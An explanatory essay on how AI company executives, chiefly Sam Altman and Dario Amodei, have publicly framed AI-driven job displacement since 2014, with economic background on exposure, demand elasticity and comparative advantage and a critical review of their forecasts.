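# How AI companies talk about job displacement, and whether their message has changed

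## What does it mean for AI to displace jobs, and why do the companies' words matter?

Since about 2014, the people who build artificial intelligence have made conflicting public predictions about how it will affect paid work. Some promised new jobs. Others warned that much office work would disappear, or proposed an income for people without work. Most of these people lead frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

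Chief executives do most of the talking about AI and jobs. Sam Altman speaks for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Mark Zuckerberg speaks for Meta, Andy Jassy for Amazon and Elon Musk for xAI. At Google and Microsoft, the heads of AI, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, speak about the subject about as much as the chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that several of these speakers softened their tone in mid-2026. By late November, however, Amodei was again warning about entry-level office jobs, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026).

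### Displacement, automation, augmentation, exposure

Job displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does the tasks. Firms can cut jobs through layoffs, which most people picture, or by leaving posts unfilled. Unfilled posts can account for more of the lost jobs, and layoff counts miss people who never get a first job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which firms can take on AI workers as well as human ones. In the runs where demand for the firms' output responded least to price, 21.6 fewer people had work, with 13.0 of those losses coming from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs.

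Automation means AI doing a task in place of a person, and augmentation means AI helping a person do it. In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a complete task, and as augmentation when the user asks for help, such as checking a draft or explaining a method. In its September 2025 *Economic Index*, Anthropic reported that users handed over a complete task in 39 percent of conversations, up from 27 percent. In January 2026, it reported that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on its consumer site, while automation dominated the traffic from software that businesses and developers connect to Claude.

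These labels describe how people use AI in a conversation, though, not how that use affects employment. An analyst who works back and forth with Claude all day is using it for augmentation, but if she now produces three people's reports, her two colleagues may still lose their jobs. Conversely, a manager who lets software do the scheduling has automated a task, and may do the rest of the job better as a result.

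Exposure, the most troublesome of the four words, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the usual test, which counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. By that test, around 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see at least half affected. The second figure depends heavily on which tools are assumed. Human raters put it at 3 percent with the language models of early 2023 and no extra software; with other generative models and supporting software, it reached as much as 49 percent. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly say that their measure does not distinguish helping workers from replacing them.

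Many readers mistake exposure for a forecast of job losses. The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas recalls that when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a weekend project ranking occupations by exposure, it went viral as such a forecast, although Karpathy cautioned on the site against reading it that way. Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 percent of it disappearing. Exposure also far exceeds what AI does today. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic compared it with actual use and found that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while Claude covered 33 percent.

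### Four claims in one sentence

An executive who says that AI will "take jobs" may be making any of these claims:

1. AI will automate tasks.
2. Some occupations will employ fewer people.
3. Unemployment will rise.
4. Labor's share of income will fall.

None of them guarantees the next. Take the step from tasks to occupations. Imas compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant does seven or eight things that depend on one another, so when AI drafts the slides she can spend longer with the client, and her work may become more valuable. The driver mostly does one thing. A company that automates driving saves the whole wage, which gives it a much stronger reason to pay for the technology. Yet the usual exposure measures rate the consultant as the more exposed of the two. (A commenter under the essay drew a less comforting conclusion for consultants: firms may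 hold off until only the last task remains, and then the job goes overnight.)

A shrinking occupation also doesn't have to raise unemployment. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of American textile, steel and car making and concluded that automation may shrink some industries while others grow, without mass unemployment, though workers may have to make disruptive moves and learn new skills. The unemployment rate can also stay flat while job prospects get worse, because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who stops looking and goes back to school isn't counted, a gap the Anthropic economists acknowledge in their own method. They calculated that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, US unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent.

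Labor's share of income is another separate measure, because it can fall while total pay rises. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) start from the identity that the total wage bill equals value added times labor's share. Suppose an industry adds 100 of value and its workers receive 60. If automation raises the value to 120 and cuts the workers' share to 55 percent, they receive 66, which is more pay but a smaller share. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers labor's share within an industry because capital takes over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). But higher productivity also raises demand for the tasks that people still do, so total demand for labor can rise or fall. In a related result, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that output per worker rises with AI in every case, but the real wage rises only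 if AI complements labor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that labor's share of income held up in the past because new tasks arrived that people did better than machines. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. So a promise that AI will create jobs largely depends on new tasks continuing to arrive fast enough. An executive can also predict both plenty of jobs and a falling labor share without contradiction.

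### Why the same automation can cut or raise employment

Imas gives an example in which ten workers each make one calculator a day. Then each worker becomes able to make ten a day, and the price drops. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker and dismisses the other nine. But if the lower price attracts enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

Which outcome occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI makes workers ten times as productive and the price falls to a tenth of what it was, sales grow by a factor of 10^*e*. Each unit needs a tenth of the labor, so employment changes by a factor of 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e* − 1).

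| Elasticity *e* | Units sold, compared with before | Workers needed, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

The technology is the same in every row, but two-thirds of the workers lose their jobs in the top row, while the workforce more than triples in the bottom one. Economists call the bottom row a case of the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. By the same argument, if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and the country ends up with more lawyers. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei himself made this argument in May 2026.

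This calculation assumes, among other things, that labor is the firm's only cost and that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. Suppose instead that wages make up 40 percent of costs, and the firm still passes on the whole saving. Tenfold productivity then reduces total cost per unit to 64 percent of its old level, rather than 10 percent. At *e* = 1.5, customers buy about 1.95 times as much, so the firm needs only about 20 of its original 100 workers even though demand is elastic.

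The calculation also assumes that *e* stays constant as the product gets cheaper. Bessen found that it changed for cloth, steel and cars. Demand was highly elastic at first, so automation added jobs for decades. Once people had enough of these goods, the same kind of progress began to reduce employment.

A third assumption is that each unit still needs a human being. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this a condition of the paradox: demand must respond to price, and firms must find it hard to replace people with technology. The simulated labor market with AI workers shows how much the result depends on this assumption. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple calculation has employment tripling, unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points. Displacement nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and 8.

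Finally, the calculation leaves out wages and time. Cheaper legal work may eventually create more jobs for lawyers, but that does little for the junior associate whose document review work has disappeared this year. A tenfold productivity gain is also far larger than the typical gains of 15 to 30 percent that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported for most experiments in real workplaces. With a gain of 25 percent, 100 workers become 89 at *e* = 0.5 and 112 at *e* = 1.5, changes that a recession or a boom could easily hide.

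Anyone who forecasts jobs from what AI can do is also guessing, even if unknowingly, how much more customers will buy if prices fall. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* lists six questions to ask before turning an exposure score into a forecast, including how elastic demand is, which tasks are exposed, and what expertise the remaining work needs. Executives seldom work through such questions in public talks.

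### Who is listening

A frontier developer talks to at least six audiences that want to hear different things about jobs. Corporate customers want to hear that the product saves money, and wages are often their largest bill. Investors want a big market, and the world's payroll is far bigger than the market for software. Workers, who have to use the tools, want to hear that the tools will help them and that they will keep their jobs. Voters want much the same for their families and towns. Lawmakers want a problem they can act on, or an assurance that none is coming. Recruits want to believe that the work is momentous and will do good. OpenAI defines its goal as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which probably does more to convince recruits that the work is momentous than that it will do good.

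A public statement reaches customers, investors and the general public at once. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks talk of replacing people may go down well with corporate customers and investors but very badly with everyone else. His example is Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Anthropic regards AI progress as inevitable and believes it is warning people, but most people think companies choose to build AI, so they take the warning as a threat.

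### Frames, cheap talk and costly signals

A frame is a choice of what to stress and what to leave out, and it suggests a cause, a judgment and a remedy. When a train is late, the operator might announce a signal failure, while the union says that the company halved the maintenance crew. Both statements may be true, but the operator's suggests bad luck and patience, while the union's suggests a culprit and more hiring. "AI will eliminate half of these jobs" and "AI will let these workers do twice as much" can likewise both be true and suggest different conclusions. Strategic framing is choosing a frame for its effect on the audience, whether or not it matches what the speaker believes.

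Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it turns out false. An example is a builder saying over coffee that the kitchen will be ready by the end of June. He may be sincere, and he may be right, but a builder who knew it would be late would say the same. A costly signal is a statement that would be expensive to make or keep if it were false. If the builder signs a contract that cuts his fee for every day he works past June 30, the customer has more reason to believe the date.

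Executives risk little with most of what they say about jobs. No one fines a chief executive for a five-year forecast that turns out to be wrong. But a statement can still hurt or help a company, depending on who hears it. An unpopular warning can lose the company goodwill even when the forecast is right, and the same warning may help it sell to employers.

### Why outsiders can't just ignore them

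The companies' words matter partly because they can see how people use AI, and hardly anyone else can. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its consumer site and developer platform. In June, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their Claude usage records, which no university could do without the company's help. The sample is unrepresentative (about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 percent of US employment), but outsiders have little comparable data. The Argument, a magazine, reported that Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data. *GPTs are GPTs*, the source of the common measure of jobs' exposure to AI, had four authors, three of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Anthropic built its own measure on that one.

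The companies' words also matter because people act on the forecasts. In a Gallup survey of US college students in October 2025, 42 percent of those working toward a bachelor's degree said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major, and 16 percent of all the students surveyed said they had already changed because of it. Fortune (2026) reported that undergraduate enrollment in computing at four-year institutions fell 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026. These figures can't establish how much of this is due to anything an executive said. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* gives a reason for caution, reporting that enrollment in engineering rose even though engineering is also rated as highly exposed to AI.

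Lawmakers rely on forecasts of AI's effect on jobs when deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment, and investors rely on them when deciding what an AI company is worth. Employers rely on them too, but their own decisions help determine whether the forecasts come true. Amodei told an audience in May 2026 that companies "have a choice" between producing the same output with fewer people and producing more with the people they have. An employer who has heard for a year that junior staff will soon be unnecessary may stop hiring them before the software can do their work.

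## What did AI companies say about jobs before 2025?

Sam Altman was writing about automation and jobs nearly two years before he co-founded OpenAI. In January 2014, while working at Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, he published *Technology and wealth inequality* on his personal blog. The essay told readers to assume that computers would replace effectively all manufacturing and most "rote work" of any kind. Altman wrote that whole classes of lost jobs were never coming back and that cities that had depended on them were in bad shape.

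Altman wrote that "a new idle class", the phrase people quote from the essay, would appear if "we cannot find a new kind of work for billions of people". Just before that, he gave reasons to expect that people would find such work: they had done so after the steam engine and again after the factory, and this time there might be "lots more programmers and startups". He preferred better education as a remedy, with a basic income of perhaps $15,000 a year as the fallback, though he doubted that the income would do much about the feeling of inequality. He hardly mentioned AI in the essay, except to say that "if really great AI comes along, all bets are off".

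### A mission to outperform people at work

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits itself to making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter on April 10 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

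OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at paid work, rather than by reasoning or learning speed. The definition concerns what a system can do, not whether anyone uses it in place of a person. It also doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't do physical work might qualify if work is measured by wages, but fail if it is measured by hours worked worldwide. The Charter doesn't discuss employment or pay. Its closest passage is a promise to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power".

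Eight days after that news report, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that experts were divided on whether AI would be good or bad for the workforce (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He cited three forecasts. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs by 2020 and create 2 million, a net loss of 5 million. The research firm Gartner expected a net gain of half a million. McKinsey's ranges for 2030 allowed for anything from a net loss of 245 million jobs to a net gain of 490 million. Clark concluded that there would be a lot of disruption and asked the government to invest more in retraining. He attached the Charter, which announced OpenAI's plan to build systems that would outperform workers at most of what they might retrain for, but he didn't comment on how that plan related to his request.

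OpenAI later also described AGI without mentioning work. By April 2024, its About page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, called AGI systems "generally smarter than humans". In April 2026, Altman published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Noahpinion counted two uses of "AGI" in the new principles, compared with twelve in the Charter.

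### The price of labor

Altman published his gloomiest text on work, *Moore's Law for Everything*, in March 2021, while he was running OpenAI and more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. In it he proposed making housing, education and food cheaper, as Moore's law had done for computing. For decades, computer chips had become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He reasoned that labor drives the cost of most things. If robots build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials they mined nearby, the house costs little more than the rent on the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent is low too.

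Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labor "will fall toward zero", which would make houses cheaper but also lower wages. He expected even more power to shift from labor to capital, and said most people would end up worse off than today if policy didn't adapt. He proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out the proceeds. He also gave dates, which he seldom did elsewhere. He predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within a decade, and do "almost everything" in the decades after that.

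### Some jobs will go, better ones will come

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Altman had a much wider audience. In February 2023 he tweeted that AI would be the greatest force for economic empowerment yet, as Fortune (2023) reported. Olivier Blanchard, a technology analyst, replied that "it could go either way" and that AI could also be the greatest force for "global disenfranchisement".

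A month later, Altman also spoke about job losses on television. In an interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News about the launch of GPT-4, he said that AI would "eliminate a lot of current jobs" and that "we can make much better ones", as quoted in Fox News' *Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation*. The interview appeared on March 16 in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). The same month, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere posted estimates of how many jobs were exposed to language models.

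Altman gave much the same two-part answer under oath on May 16, 2023. The transcript is in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal called the effect on jobs his "biggest nightmare" and asked whether Altman shared the concern. Altman expected a significant impact that was "very difficult to predict". GPT-4 was a tool, he said, good at "doing tasks, not jobs". It would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones "that we believe will be much better". Softening the blow would be mostly the government's job. (The oath adds little here. Nobody can convict a witness of perjury for an optimistic forecast.)

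Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, answered that "past performance history is not a guarantee of the future". He said new technology had always brought new professions, but he thought AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He also pointed out that Altman had answered only half of the question and had not named his own worst fear. Altman then agreed that very powerful systems would change the situation, but said he was "more optimistic" that people would keep finding new things to do. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

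Some critics say that when AI executives give answers like that one, they draw attention to catastrophic risks and away from nearer problems such as lost jobs. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) relays this argument and cites the Senate hearing as support, but Altman answered the question about jobs directly there, though he didn't rank jobs first among his fears. The paper also counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that "safe" and its variants peaked at 687 mentions in 2024. Its year-by-year table includes no word for jobs or labor, so it can't show whether the company neglected the subject.

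In June 2023 an interviewer in India raised the same worry with Altman about the country's many people in rote work. According to Fortune (2023), he replied that "some jobs will go away" but that there would be "new, better jobs", though they were hard to imagine. He also used a version of the Jevons argument, saying that the world wants far more software than programmers can supply, so more productive programmers needn't mean fewer of them. He was blunter in *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*, Andersen's (2023) profile for The Atlantic, where he said that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" and complained about colleagues in the field who pretend otherwise.

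By October, Altman's main worry was speed. He said that about half of all jobs disappear or change completely every century or so, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as "not afraid of that at all", but he thought society had to confront how fast it would happen this time. His concern about speed is reasonable, because losing half of all jobs over a century means losing about 0.7 percent of them a year, which retirements alone could absorb, while losing half in a decade means losing almost 7 percent a year.

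### Copilots, collaborators and chat

Microsoft, Google and Meta launched their assistants in the same period and mostly avoided the subject. Microsoft introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot on March 16, 2023, the day Altman's ABC interview appeared, as a "copilot for work" that would draft documents and summarize meetings while the user stayed in charge. The name came from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had presented in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". In the terms of this subject, "copilot" is a promise of augmentation: the human being still flies the plane. It isn't a promise about how many people will work in the cockpit. (Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until automation made the third seat unnecessary.)

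When Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, chief executive Sundar Pichai presented it as an aid to curiosity and creativity that could, for instance, explain a space telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. That April, he told the CBS program 60 Minutes that AI would affect writers, accountants, architects and software engineers, among others. But he again described AI as a helper, saying that in five to ten years a radiologist would have an AI collaborator that sorted the morning's cases by urgency.

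Meta launched its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in September 2023, for things like planning a trip with friends in a group chat. Meta didn't discuss jobs at the launch, but it had little reason to. Microsoft's silence is more significant because it was selling office software to employers, who could use the "productivity growth" it advertised to cut staff.

### Two essays in the autumn of 2024

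On September 23, 2024, Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, another essay for general readers. He expected a "significant change in labor markets (good and bad) in the coming years", but thought most jobs would change "more slowly than most people think". He had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if those things didn't look like "real jobs" to people today, and added that nobody looks back and wishes they were a lamplighter. He also thought superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (3,000 days from then is December 2032).

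Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October. Most of the essay is about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He thought AI powerful enough to do this could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He argued that workers would do well at first, because as long as AI handles only 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent grows until it employs almost everyone, at better pay. Even when AI could do everything better, comparative advantage would protect people for a while. But in the long run, which he did not date, AI would become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage would no longer protect them, and the present economic system would stop making sense.

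Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or plan 50 lessons, while a person can draft two contracts or plan two lessons. The system is far better at both, but it gives up two contracts for every lesson it plans, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in planning lessons, and total output is higher if the person does that and the system drafts contracts. That holds only while hours of AI are scarce. If anyone can rent another hour for a dollar, a lesson plan costs two cents, and the person who plans two an hour can charge no more than four cents for the hour. Noah Smith of Noahpinion adds that people's remaining advantage loses value as data centers compete with them for land and energy.

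### Did Altman change gradually?

Smith describes Altman's record as "more evolution than revolution". He says Altman once seemed to share the common view that AI exists to make people obsolete, later said it would create new tasks, and was never quite as gloomy as some colleagues. The table sorts the record by the four claims about AI taking jobs: AI automates tasks (1), some occupations shrink (2), unemployment rises (3), and labor's share of income falls (4).

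| Date | Speaker and audience | Claims | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Altman, blog readers | 1 and 2; 3 only if new work fails to appear | None |
| April 2018 | Clark, Congress | 1 and 2; undecided on 3 | 2020 and 2030, from other people's forecasts |
| March 2021 | Altman, blog readers | 1, and in substance 4 | 5 years, 10 years, then decades |
| March 2023 | Altman, television viewers | 2, with better jobs to follow | None |
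| May 2023 | Altman, senators | 1 and 2, with better jobs to follow | None |
| September 2024 | Altman, blog readers | Labor market change, good and bad; no fear of 3 | "Coming years" |
| October 2024 | Amodei, general readers | 1 soon; paid work loses its central role later | "Long run" |

None of these speakers gave a probability for any of the claims, so it is almost impossible to score the forecasts and hard to tell whether the speakers have changed their minds.

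The record supports Smith only in part. He makes the early Altman sound too pessimistic, since in 2014 Altman barely discussed AI and hoped that new jobs might replace the lost ones. Altman's tone also did not become steadily more optimistic after that. His bleakest text is the one from 2021, which argued for taxing and redistributing wealth, a case that depends on the problem being large. In 2023 he went further than he had in 2014 and told television viewers, senators and an audience in India that the new jobs could or would be better.

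His view most plausibly changed on how quickly AI would affect work. In 2021 he wrote that the social and economic change was coming "sooner than most people believe", and in October 2023 he said its speed was the thing to confront. By September 2024, he was saying that most jobs would change more slowly than people think. The earlier statements may have been about the whole economy and the later one about the typical job, but a reader worried about next year's work would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

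Smith's comparison with colleagues fits 2023 better. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk told the British prime minister that "there will come a point where no job is needed". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expected AI to be able to do "80% of 80% of all jobs" within ten years, or 64 percent of all work if jobs are counted equally. At the conference where Khosla spoke, Altman asked for help with "this transition". But Altman's 2021 statement about the price of labor was no milder than what Amodei wrote in 2024.

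### Can the mission and the promise both be true?

OpenAI aimed to build systems that would outperform people at most valuable work, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised people better jobs. Although his remark about tasks and jobs concerned GPT-4, which fell well short of the Charter's definition, and he conceded to Marcus that more powerful systems would be different, he also said that people would keep finding new things to do. He repeated this in a 2024 essay, where he said superintelligence was perhaps eight years away, so he meant the promise to hold even if OpenAI achieved its aim.

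The Charter's definition covers economically valuable work in general, including work that doesn't exist yet, so the word "most" is less reassuring than it might appear. When new tasks kept people employed in the past, it was because people did those tasks better than machines. A system that meets the definition would outperform people at most new tasks too, unless the new work falls in the part it can't do or customers insist on a human being.

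Altman's statements from 2021 and 2024 are consistent if people stay busy but earn little from their work and get most of their income from other sources. Some people would welcome that, but it is very different from the "far greater jobs" he described to the Senate. His evidence for those jobs was the history of earlier technological revolutions, none of which produced a machine that could outperform people at most of their work.

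## Who warned of mass job losses in 2025 and early 2026, and who disagreed?

In an interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) on May 28, 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that within one to five years, half of entry-level office jobs could disappear because of AI, and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. He thought technology, finance, law and consulting were at risk. AI executives had mostly kept such warnings vague until then. Axios, not Amodei, coined the phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which became associated with the forecast.

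### What Amodei predicted in May 2025

Axios paraphrased the two figures, saying what "could" happen, and Amodei gave no probability. The closest statement in his own words is a scenario in which "cancer is cured", the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget balances and "20% of people don't have jobs". The next day he told CNN that he had no exact timeline (Maruf, *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*). He also made the outcome depend on what governments and companies do. On 60 Minutes that November, he said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there wouldn't be a significant impact on jobs (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). If unemployment is 5 percent in 2030, he could therefore say that he had only described a risk, or that people had acted on his warning.

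Axios also described how Amodei and others feared the job losses would happen. Employers would first stop opening new posts, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace existing workers, and the public would notice late.

Amodei's evidence was thin. He said AI could already summarize documents, turn a pile of sources into a report and write code about as well as "a smart college student". Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning* reported that he also pointed to Anthropic's usage data, in which about 40 percent of use was automation and the share was growing. But his estimate for job losses, half of all entry-level jobs, can't be derived from those data. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) complained that he cited no research for the 50 percent figure.

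Amodei's two figures, the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, are also hard to reconcile. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent means about 10 million more people out of work, and raising it to 20 percent means about 27 million. If all 27 million had lost entry-level office jobs, and those were half of such jobs, there must have been 54 million to begin with, or about a third of all US employment. Unemployment of 10 percent is compatible with losing half of entry-level office jobs, but 20 percent would also require job losses well above entry level, or a recession.

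The labor economist Aaron Sojourner checked the scenario of fast growth and high unemployment for CNN and found that labor productivity would have to jump about 30 percent. If employment fell from 96 to 80 of every 100 workers in a year while total output grew 10 percent, each remaining worker would have to produce about 32 percent more. If the same fall took five years, with output growing 10 percent a year, each would have to produce nearly twice as much. Sojourner called the jump "wildly unprecedented" and noted that productivity grew by only 2 to 3 percent when computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s. That is a good reason for doubt, though Amodei's argument depends on AI having no precedent.

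He said he spoke up because other AI leaders hadn't said enough and he wanted to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. Axios reported that several of those leaders had privately told its reporters they shared his fear. Two Anthropic researchers were just as gloomy on a podcast, where they said to expect a "pretty terrible decade" if AI automated office work while robotics lagged behind (Nolan, 2025).

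### A general labor substitute

Amodei (2026) supplied the missing argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January. He starts by accepting the history that optimists usually cite. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines first made farmers more productive and raised their wages, then took over whole parts of the job. Even when machines did 90 percent of the job, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm work collapsed, but people found work in factories and later in offices.

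He would "bet pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI, for four reasons.

One is speed. In two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People can't retrain that fast. He concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, since labor markets could still recover.

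Amodei bases his long-run claim on the breadth of AI's abilities, calling it "a general labor substitute for humans". He argues that a plow replaces one kind of work, while AI is coming to match the general range of human mental abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try the other two, but AI affects all three at once. He also expects AI to be good at whatever new jobs appear.

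Amodei also argues that AI is matching less able workers first and then moving up the range of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression starting in office work generally. A worker whose trade disappears can learn another, but one whom AI outperforms at thinking in general has no obvious alternative, and Amodei fears an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". This argument doesn't fit well with his forecast about entry-level jobs. A first-year lawyer is usually very able but lacks experience, which she can get if somebody hires her. Replacing beginners would harm different people than replacing less able workers, and would call for different remedies.

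Amodei's last reason is that AI companies can fix the weaknesses that leave work for people. In his October 2024 essay, he argued that the parts of each job that AI couldn't do would protect workers for a while, but he now stresses how quickly those parts shrink. Developers measure what a model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them, often fixing a weakness within months. Early image generators, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people mistook for a permanent limit.

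This last argument is most convincing for coding, where a test can show whether a program works. It is harder to collect and grade a thousand examples of a junior consultant calming a nervous client. That difficulty may only slow the process, but a delay matters because the forecast has a deadline.

Amodei also answers four objections:

- **Companies adopt technology slowly.** He agrees, and says this is why he allows up to five years for the job losses although he suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will arrive much sooner. If big firms are too slow, startups with few employees may replace them.
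- **People can move to physical work.** Machines already do much of it, and powerful AI would speed up robotics.
- **Some work needs a human touch.** He is less sure here, but doubts that there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone. His own sister, he writes, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers during a difficult pregnancy.
- **Comparative advantage will protect people.** If AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make it not worth hiring them.

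To see how the last reply works, suppose an AI system is a thousand times faster than a person, so it does an hour of that person's work in under four seconds. If explaining the task to the person takes the system ten seconds, it saves time by doing the task itself.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told CNN in 2025 that the economy has always created new jobs, but that intelligent machines could do those too and would probably learn them faster than people. Unlike most critics of Amodei's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it didn't go far enough. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, on his blog thezvi, he calls its labor argument solid but "highly tentative and conservative", because AI as powerful as Amodei describes would transform far more than employment. He also gave such AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while Amodei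 thought it could be as little as one to two years away.

The credibility of Amodei's forecast depends largely on how fast ordinary companies adopt AI, because half of entry-level jobs can't disappear until they do. His record on predicting adoption is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalls his prediction in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months. That turned out to be largely true at Anthropic, but the share was 20 to 40 percent at most other businesses. Amodei was roughly right about what the technology could do but too early about how fast ordinary companies would use it.

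The essay also leaves unclear how confident Amodei is. Near the beginning, he writes that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". But in the section on jobs he makes a fairly confident prediction, and near the end of that section he writes that "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

### Suleyman, Musk and Zuckerberg

Other executives also named dates, some of them sooner. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably" have an AI that year capable of working as a sort of mid-level engineer. Axios reported that he expected this to eventually reduce the need for people to do such work.

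Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, predicted the shortest timeline for automating office work as a whole. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months. Three years earlier, Microsoft had launched Copilot with the promise that the user would stay in charge. Still, Suleyman was talking about tasks rather than jobs. Fortune left out both "most" and "tasks" when it reported in a headline that he gave all white-collar work 18 months.

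Elon Musk went furthest but sounded the most cheerful. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, he said that work would be optional in perhaps 10 to 20 years. He compared it to growing vegetables in the backyard when you could buy them at a store. Work is optional only for people with another source of income, so his forecast also assumes that someone will provide that income.

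### OpenAI and Google take the middle

Sam Altman gave the same two-part answer he had given since 2023. In a February 2025 essay he wrote that people "will find new things to do", though these "may not look very much like the jobs of today". Noahpinion quotes this line as typical of him, but the quotation leaves out his worry that the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up. In June he wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would get richer so fast that it could consider policies it never could before.

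Altman disagreed with Amodei's forecast when the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork asked about it in June 2025. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company had seen no evidence of its customers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Lightcap was describing what had happened so far, but Amodei's forecast was about the following one to five years. Amodei later complained that some critics had missed the time range, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

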